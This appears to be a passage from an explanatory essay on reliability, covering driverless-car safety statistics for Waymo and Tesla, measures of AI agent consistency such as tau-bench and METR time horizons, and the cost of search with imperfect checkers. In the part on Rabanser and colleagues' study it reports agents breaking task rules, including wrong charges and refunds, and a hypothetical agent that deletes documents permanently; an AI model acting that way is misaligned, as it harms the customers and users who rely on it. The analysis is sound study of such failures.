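Pomerleau gave both of his forecasts to Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, so his account of the earlier one relies on memory. Musk's forecast appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) dates Waymo's first public driverless service to October 2020.

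Most of these forecasts were a few years too early if one rival service in one city counts as fulfilling them. They were off by much more if they referred to cars that can drive anywhere, which nobody could buy in 2026. The better demonstrations of the 2010s did not make forecasters more accurate, because a short ride includes few of the situations that caused the delay.

### Why the rare situations took longest

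A test car meets ordinary traffic thousands of times a day, so engineers can find and correct its mistakes there quickly. Mistakes in unusual situations take longer to find and correct because there are so many kinds of situation. Suppose a car would mishandle 1,000 kinds and meets each once in 10 million miles. It will meet one of them every 10,000 miles, roughly a year's driving for many people. A team that tests for a million miles will see only about 95 of the 1,000. If it corrects all 95, the car will still meet a situation it cannot handle about every 11,000 miles.

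Engineers also can't let failures run their course, because they are too dangerous. A safety driver who sees a car heading for a barrier takes the wheel, and the team then has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. This matters most at high speed. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Freeways normally have no junctions or pedestrians, but a car may be travelling at 65 miles an hour when it misreads roadworks.

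### The march of nines

Karpathy describes the slow improvement as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. He says each further nine takes about the same amount of work, so the work needed to reach a failure rate $f$ is proportional to $\log_{10}(1/f)$.

Karpathy's rule makes an impressive demonstration look much less like a nearly finished product. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the research institute RAND, gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of American driving. That is one every 1.3 million miles, or about six nines. A car that drove 99% of miles safely and injured someone on each of the rest would have two nines. By Karpathy's rule, its engineers would have done a third of the work.

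His evidence is mainly his own experience. He estimated that his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla, but he gave no measurements of the failure rate or the work. There is also reason to doubt the rule, because each nine makes failures ten times rarer, so engineers who learn from failures on the road must drive ten times as far to see the same number. The work can stay constant only if each mile takes much less work to collect, or if engineers find most faults in some other way.

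Waymo's crash counts allow a rough check of Karpathy's rule. According to the company, its cars had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in their first 71.1 million driverless miles. By June 2026 they had had about 79 in 271.3 million. The latest 200 million miles therefore had about 45, and the rate fell from 0.48 to 0.22 per million miles. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also reports a falling crash rate, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. But halving the rate is only about a third of a nine, and it took nearly three times as many miles as Waymo had driven before. The check is unfair to Karpathy in one respect, since even perfect software could not prevent every crash that other drivers cause. His rule is plausible, but nobody has published the figures on work and failures that would test it.

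### How many miles a safety claim needs

Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation behind the rule of three then gives the distance that a car must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

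Showing that self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take nearly 9 billion miles for a car as safe as a human driver.

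In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that this was nowhere near enough to calculate safety rates. An average human driver has a better than 98% chance of driving that far without a death.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly reach Kalra and Paddock's figure, but that figure requires miles without a death. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. Waymo's car was not at fault, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes deaths caused by someone else's mistake. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately.

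### Ways to manage with fewer miles

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster. By the same formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car injures no more people than human drivers do. Drawing conclusions about deaths from injuries assumes that the ratio between them stays roughly the same. A car that caused 80% fewer injuries would still kill as many people as human drivers do if each injury were five times as likely to be fatal.

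Driverless cars can also injure people in ways that human drivers rarely do. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. By then, Cruise's cars had traveled millions of miles without a driver.

Engineers can use simulation to test dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence about those crashes if the simulated cars and people behave realistically, but they are no evidence about accidents like Cruise's, because a collection of human crashes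 does not include them.

Gradual release means starting with a few cars in easy places, correcting the failures that appear, and expanding if the record is good. California requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before offering a commercial service. Its draft rules for heavy lorries would require a company to drive at least 500,000 miles at each testing stage, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*.

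A million miles without an injury would still leave an upper bound on the injury rate of three per million miles, about four times the average for American driving. A million-mile threshold can therefore expose a bad system but cannot show that a good one is as safe as human drivers. For this reason, gradual release relies on continued monitoring after the permit is issued. It also assumes that each stage resembles the next, and that new software does not bring back old faults or add worse ones.

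### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's comparison covers driverless trips through June 2026 on roads other than freeways. The expected numbers below are what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Some counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
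| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 436 | 79 |

Waymo's count includes crashes that were another driver's fault. Three serious crashes are few enough for luck to matter, but even if nine were typical over that distance, the reduction would still be about 84%. The count could also be slightly low, because Waymo classifies a case as "unknown" until it gets the police report.

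The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the human baseline. After Waymo adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is 0.67, about 66% lower than the human rate in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, its advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%.

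A harder objection is that the average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, and a passenger may want a taxi that is safer than a sober professional. Nobody records how many miles sober drivers travel, so Waymo cannot calculate their crash rate. But if impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all injury crashes while driving a tenth of the miles, the remaining drivers would still have about 2.1 injury crashes per million miles, three times Waymo's rate.

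Waymo's cars can also be compared with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment. In a 25-million-mile study conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Outsiders have checked parts of this evidence. Peer reviewers have examined the main methods, although Waymo's researchers wrote the papers. The crash reports go to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo publishes the data behind its comparison so that others can repeat the calculation, but they still have to rely on the company for the number of miles its cars have driven.

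### Failures without a crash

Some serious failures do not appear in these figures because nobody was hurt. By 1 December 2025, the Austin school district had recorded 20 cases that school year of a Waymo illegally passing a stopped school bus. Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November, and it recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA was investigating whether the software update had worked, because most of the violations came after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

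Baron reports that Waymo's other co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called an earlier school-bus incident an "edge case", but school buses are on the road every school day. The software was not always the cause. In January 2026, a car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote worker about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

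In May 2026, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. These incidents are strong evidence that the cars mishandle particular situations, much as the damaged O-rings were evidence of a fault in the shuttle's boosters before anyone died. They are weak evidence about the overall injury rate, which already reflects millions of miles. But that rate can be low even if the risk to a small group, such as children getting off a bus, is high.

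### Tesla's evidence

Most of Tesla's miles come from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that drives while the owner watches and takes over when necessary. In October 2026, Tesla reported 1,579 serious collisions in 9.48 billion miles over a year, or one every 6 million miles, and estimated the US average at one every 660,000. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* points out that Teslas with their safety features on had one every 2 million miles when people drove them by hand, so much of the ninefold advantage comes from the cars and their owners, who also choose when to switch the system on.

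Even a fair comparison would measure the system and the driver together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 999 of every 1,000. Together they would crash once in 10 million miles, but the software alone would crash once in 10,000. Billions of supervised miles are therefore weak evidence of driverless safety unless Tesla also publishes how often drivers had to intervene and why.

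Tesla's robotaxis provide more direct evidence. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that they drove 3.1 million miles without an employee on board between 22 January and 18 October 2026, with no injuries by Tesla's count. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If the robotaxis were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of no injury crashes would be about one in 9,000.

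Tesla counts injuries only when the robotaxi made the first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and a person in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo's method would include that crash. Tesla would still be well below the estimate for human drivers if it added the crash, which is encouraging, but Tesla calculated that estimate itself. The record is also too short to show anything about the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, because human drivers would be expected to hit only about 0.5 of them over the same distance.

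Remote operators may also be doing some of the driving. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (2026) describes five low-speed crashes that happened after a remote operator took control, some with a safety monitor on board. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take control. Waymo says its remote staff advise the car but do not drive it. By December, Tesla was claiming more than 10 million autonomous miles, but UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles* notes that it was unclear whether the total included supervised trips.

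### Which roads the evidence covers

At most, one can now claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. None of these places has much snow. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas with Waymo service, so the comparison does not yet cover most of them. The evidence that Tesla's cars have low injury rates in parts of Texas and Florida is tentative and comes from about one ninetieth of Waymo's mileage.

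Waymo's freeway service shows why the list of places matters. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, after more than 100 million driverless miles on other roads. It stopped in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones, and it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), and expanded its California service area in August.

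On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, so their drives are not independent trials, as those of three human drivers might be. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway rides in other states too. The ban will last until the company can show that its cars recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles.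 Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

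## AI agents: tasks done sometimes and tasks done every time

Waymo's cars had few crashes per mile, yet several drove into the same construction zone on the same day. An average can hide a similar pattern in AI agents' work. Suppose two agents each succeed on 50% of their attempts. The steady agent always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while the erratic agent has an even chance on every attempt at every task. Over ten attempts at each task, the steady agent solves 50% of the tasks at least once and the same 50% every time. The erratic agent solves about 99.9% of them at least once, but only about 0.1% every time.

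A programmer with good automatic tests would prefer the erratic agent, while an airline would prefer the steady one, provided it can find out which requests to send to a person. The two agents would score about the same on a test that runs each task only once.

### Counting every attempt

Yao and colleagues introduced the every-time rate in 2024 and applied it to τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training more reliable agents, describes the retail part of τ-bench, which has 115 tasks, such as exchanges, returns and changes of address. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can alter the shop's records. Yao and colleagues found that even the best models of the time, such as GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. In retail, the every-time rate over eight attempts was below 25%.

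Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay arguing that AI is still too unreliable for most office work, collects 2026 results from stronger models on harder tests. On a banking version of τ-bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 37% of attempts and completed about 21% of the tasks four times out of four. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 2% of them all four times. GPT-5.5 was therefore much more like the steady agent than the erratic one, and a bank that could recognise the easy fifth of requests might get dependable work from it on those.

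The results were different on TaxBench, a test built from real tax work. GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded on about 78% of attempts, and its reported rate of succeeding on all five attempts at a task was about 29%, which is roughly 0.78 to the fifth power. Either the model was about equally likely to fail on every task, which would be unusual, or someone calculated the 29% from the 78% instead of counting the tasks it completed all five times. A tax firm would want to know which, because if the failures always fall on the same tasks, it can assign those tasks elsewhere.

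### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure agents' dependability separately from their success rate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

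Each model attempted each task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used a separate language model to check for broken rules. They used the results to calculate twelve metrics, grouped under four headings.

| Heading | What the metrics cover |
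|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change, or somebody rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score |
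| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The metric for consistent outcomes is the easiest to connect with the two imaginary agents. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed, and there are $T$ tasks, the score is

$$1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t).$$

For the steady agent, $\hat p_t$ is always 1 or 0, so every term in the sum is 0 and the agent scores 1. For the erratic agent, $\hat p_t$ is about 0.5, so every term is close to one quarter and the score is close to 0. In practice its score would be higher, because five attempts can't split evenly between success and failure. An agent with a random 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 0.2 on average, so a low score above zero may not indicate any consistency.

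An agent that fails every time also scores 1 for consistency, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from success. As a result, a model can become more useful while its score falls. Suppose an old model always solves 20% of the tasks and never solves the others, while a new one always solves 60% and solves the rest half the time. Consistency falls from 1 to 0.6, although the new model can be relied on to solve three times as many tasks.

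Rabanser and colleagues found that, over 24 months of model releases, average success rose much faster than their overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Some of this lag may come from models becoming less consistent as they begin to solve hard tasks occasionally instead of always failing them. The results by difficulty offer some support for this, since certain models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they kept failing them.

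Most models recovered well from broken tools and changed formats, but several did noticeably worse on GAIA when the same request was worded differently. Newer models, especially Anthropic's, gave confidence ratings closer to their average success rates, but on GAIA they had not become better at telling which of their answers were right. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help its user decide which answers to check. If the steady agent had this weakness, its user would have to find out by trial and error which half of the tasks it fails.

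Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind. From the detailed results, Arachne highlights medium- to high-severity violations in 6% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 12% for Claude Opus 4.7, rates that an airline would not accept from a human agent.

Larger models were not always more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and therefore varies more between attempts. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is correct.

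The evidence has limits. With only 26 airline tasks, one task changes the success rate by almost four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and better software might have made the same models steadier. Their safety results depend on another language model's judgement. They also turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it, so people who use the normal settings may see less consistency. The study covers models only up to mid-2026, so it can't show whether the flagship models released that autumn are steadier.

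### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers need to do more than raise average success, because current models are far from perfect. They accept that a model that always succeeds is automatically consistent. The table shows how much the every-time rate can vary between agents with the same average success rate. In the middle column, the agent is equally likely to fail on every task, while in the last, all its failures fall on the same tasks.

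| Average success rate | Every-time rate over ten attempts, failures spread evenly | Every-time rate over ten attempts, failures on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99.9% |

Any agent with the same average falls between the two columns. At 50% or 90%, the average is a poor guide to how dependable the agent is, so the reply is right for most current agents on realistic work. At 99%, the objection is nearly right about consistency over ten attempts, but it still leaves out how severe the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each succeed on 80% of tasks. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes deletes documents permanently.

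In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated how high average success would have to be before the nature of the failures stopped mattering. For an agent working alone where the stakes are high, they put it at between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubted that agents built on language models were on track to get there. They acknowledged that they could be wrong, since a straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. They did not expect this, because they thought each tenfold cut in unreliability would be about as hard as the last. Karpathy said the same about self-driving cars, but the rule is untested for both cars and agents.

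They also distinguish agents that help a person from agents that replace one. An agent that gets 90% of tasks right and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant to someone who reviews its work, which is why programmers have widely adopted coding assistants despite their mistakes. If nobody reviews the agent's work, every failure reaches the customer.

### From 50% to 80%

METR's usual time horizon is the length of task at which its fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed 50% of the time. METR also publishes a stricter horizon, set at 80%. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Raising the standard from 50% to 80% shortened the horizon by a factor of almost eleven.

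In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why agents do worse on longer tasks. He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the work, measured in human time, and that one failure ruins the task. This is the calculation for a job with many steps that must all succeed, applied to very short steps. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length $t$ is

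$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The success rate halves with each additional $h$, much as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives

$$t_{80} = h\log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32\,h,$$

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one. For Opus 4.5, this predicts 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate. The table compares the model with a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through its two estimates.

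| Required success rate | Longest task, by Ord's model | Longest task, by METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

Only the first two figures in the last column are METR's estimates. We can infer little about high reliability from them, because two reasonable curves through the same 50% point differ almost fortyfold at 99%, as the last row shows.

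The mismatch at 80% suggests that length is not the only thing that makes a task hard. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks, whatever their length, and has a constant failure rate on the others, with a half-life of 37 minutes. It would succeed on about 80% of 27-minute tasks and about 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, which matches METR's estimates for Opus 4.5. The example is too simple, because no real agent can do half of all tasks however long they are. But it shows that a mixture of tasks an agent always completes and tasks it often fails can produce a wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR's results for GPT-5, which always solved some tasks near its horizon and never solved others, also suggest such a mixture.

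The measure of length may also be a problem. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised how carefully METR built its tasks but called its premise flawed, partly because METR uses human time to measure how hard a task is for an AI system. If two tasks each take a person half an hour but one is far harder for a machine, the curve will be shallower than Ord's model predicts.

Later work supports this objection. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 was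 near the upper end of this range, so a small drop in its success rate could shorten the horizon a great deal.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. So Marcus had a good objection to reading a horizon as a literal number of hours, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that horizons have grown fast. If METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

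The horizons of more recent models are difficult to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon was about 4 hours and the 50% horizon was at least 16. Sixteen hours is the most that METR can measure, so the ratio between the two could be more than four. A ratio of four would be close to Ord's prediction and might suggest that agents have become steadier, but METR had also changed its set of tasks since the first estimate for Opus 4.5.

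### Whether occasional success becomes regular

The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 would have to double about 3.4 times to reach its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates are closer to four. If both horizons keep growing at the same pace, it would take 14 months to two years for the best agents to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time.

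Agents have recently done better than that on METR's kind of work. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on the original tasks. By early 2026, well under a year later, Mythos Preview could do tasks of about four hours 80% of the time. METR's paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This seems to conflict with what Rabanser and colleagues found because the two groups mean different things by "reliability". In METR's sense, an agent that makes fewer mistakes in a long task is more reliable, whereas Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics so that a higher average success rate would not automatically raise them.

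Benchmark scores in other fields have risen even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of mathematics problems hard enough to challenge professional researchers. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it later solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Between the two results, Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. If errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong on 42% of the Tier 4 problems, the original score would have been about 9% without them, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

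Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. In this test, an AI system must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The best leading model scored about 0.5% when ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The low score in March was therefore not a sign of a lasting inability.

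These results are evidence that a low score on a well-defined test often precedes a high one, but they are weaker evidence about dependability. A model that scored 5% on FrontierMath solved a few of the problems, which does not show that it solved each problem once in twenty attempts. The high scores also come from small tests. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 43 problems is compatible with a failure rate of about 7% on similar ones.

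### How training turns occasional success into regular success

One reason for these rapid rises is reinforcement learning, which developers can use to turn occasional success into regular success. For problems with checkable answers, they let a model make many attempts, score them automatically, and adjust the model to make the successful attempts more likely. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, each with a 5% chance of success, there is a 56% chance that at least one succeeds and can be reinforced. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, that falls to 1.6%, and if the model can never solve the problem, there is no success to reinforce.

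In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University asked whether such training does anything else. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing each up to hundreds of attempts at a problem. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems at least once when given very many. The researchers concluded that training mostly made models more likely to find solutions they could already find, and could even leave them unable to find some of these.

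An invented example shows how both results can hold. Before training, a model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems out of 100, and no chance on the other 20. After training, it has a 90% chance on 60 problems and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate rises from 4% to 54%, but the number of problems it solves at least once in 100 attempts falls from about 80 to 60. The trained model is far better for a user who gets one answer per problem, but worse for a user who can check hundreds, because it can no longer solve 20 of the problems.

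Other researchers disputed the conclusion. A group at Nvidia reported that longer training on more varied tasks let a small model solve some problems that the original version had failed on every attempt. Another group argued that the original models often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning, and that the trained models remained ahead when only well-reasoned answers counted. The two sides disagree about whether training can create new abilities, but both accept that it can make occasional success much more frequent. Yue and colleagues' results suggest, however, that training may also eliminate some occasional successes.

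The method works best where a program can check the answer, and gains have been concentrated there. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) described large improvements during 2025 in areas where answers are easy to verify. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25% that year. Training AI to choose a promising research direction is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

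### Which tests people choose

Researchers usually choose benchmark tasks that are hard for current models but easy to score, so benchmarks are not a random sample of what people want agents to do. Easy scoring also makes similar tasks useful for training. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work. A program can score all of METR's tasks, none involves working with other autonomous agents, and very few penalize mistakes. An agent that makes a bad edit to a test file may recover and still pass, but it may be unable to undo a bad edit to a customer's account.

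A system can therefore score well on a benchmark long before it becomes a dependable product. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Benchmarks also measure average performance, while a user may depend on the worst case. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, alyssavance (2022) used this difference to explain why self-driving cars had lagged behind other AI. The best programs for recognising handwritten digits were right about 99.9% of the time, and a test with 10,000 images, some of them ambiguous, could hardly measure higher accuracy. She roughly estimated that human drivers make a fatal mistake in about one in ten billion decisions.

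Small changes can make a test much more like real work. One benchmark in Arachne's collection removes information the agent needs, or gives it contradictory instructions, and checks whether it asks for help. When the benchmark first appeared, models with complete information solved about 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When information was missing or contradictory, they solved 4–24%. In another test, a coding agent using Claude Fable 5 wrote working code for 72.6% of 200 tasks, but the code was secure for only 29%, so a developer who tested only whether it worked would have accepted many insecure programs.

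Arachne also objects to reading too much into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. None of these benchmarks reports the share of tasks a model completes on every attempt, and Epoch uses the model's best result on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what the model can do. That is a sensible way to measure capability, and Epoch is open about it, but an employer who wants to know what the model will typically do needs another measure.

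### Evidence from real work

The best test of whether benchmark gains carry over is to count successes on work that people need done. In 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often agents completed tasks for their own staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reached 80% success on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

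Part of the gap comes from how people measure time. METR's testers usually came to each task with little background, as a new contractor would, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for this would still leave a gap of three to four times, and it would not explain why, by Naam's reading, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicted. Staff may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hold the success rate down. To test this, OpenAI would have to give new models a fixed sample of old requests.

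METR has been looking for the same gap, and its newest results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new kinds of test and was not surprised by the results.

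METR had been similarly cautious two weeks earlier, after examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index behind this estimate covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

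An occasional success on a task that can be checked easily and accurately is therefore fairly good evidence that later models will succeed often. It is much weaker evidence on open-ended work, because developers have no equally simple way to train on it and the available measures show slower progress. Companies that use agents have mostly had people supervise them closely. A survey that Arachne cites found that 68% of agents in real use in early 2026 took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

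## Proofs and cyberattacks: where one success is enough

A low success rate is good enough when attempts take little time or money, failures do little harm, and a checker can pick out the success. A program that fails to prove an important theorem 99 times in 100 may still be worth running, because the mathematician can throw the failures away. A customer-service agent that failed that often would be useless.

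### What a search costs

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, a search takes $1/p$ attempts on average to find its first success. At a success rate of 1%, that is 100 attempts, but about 37% of searches would still have found nothing by then. A 95% chance of success requires about 300 attempts.

Let $c$ be the cost of making and checking one attempt, and $h$ the harm that each failure does. The expected cost of one success is then

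$$\frac{c+(1-p)h}{p}.$$

If each attempt costs $1 and has a 1% chance of success, a success costs $100 on average when failures do no harm. If each failure also does $50 of damage, the average rises to about $5,050.

The checker can go wrong too. Suppose that it accepts every right answer, but also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

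With $p$ at 1%, 10,000 attempts produce about 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. A checker that passes 0.1% of wrong answers lets about 10 of them through, so 91% of the accepted answers are right. A checker that catches 95% of wrong answers still lets 495 through, so only 17% of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts does not raise either percentage, because the numbers of right and wrong accepted answers grow at the same rate.

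Rejecting right answers is usually less serious than accepting wrong ones. If a checker accepts 0.1% of wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, the search takes twice as long, but 83% of the answers the checker accepts are still right.

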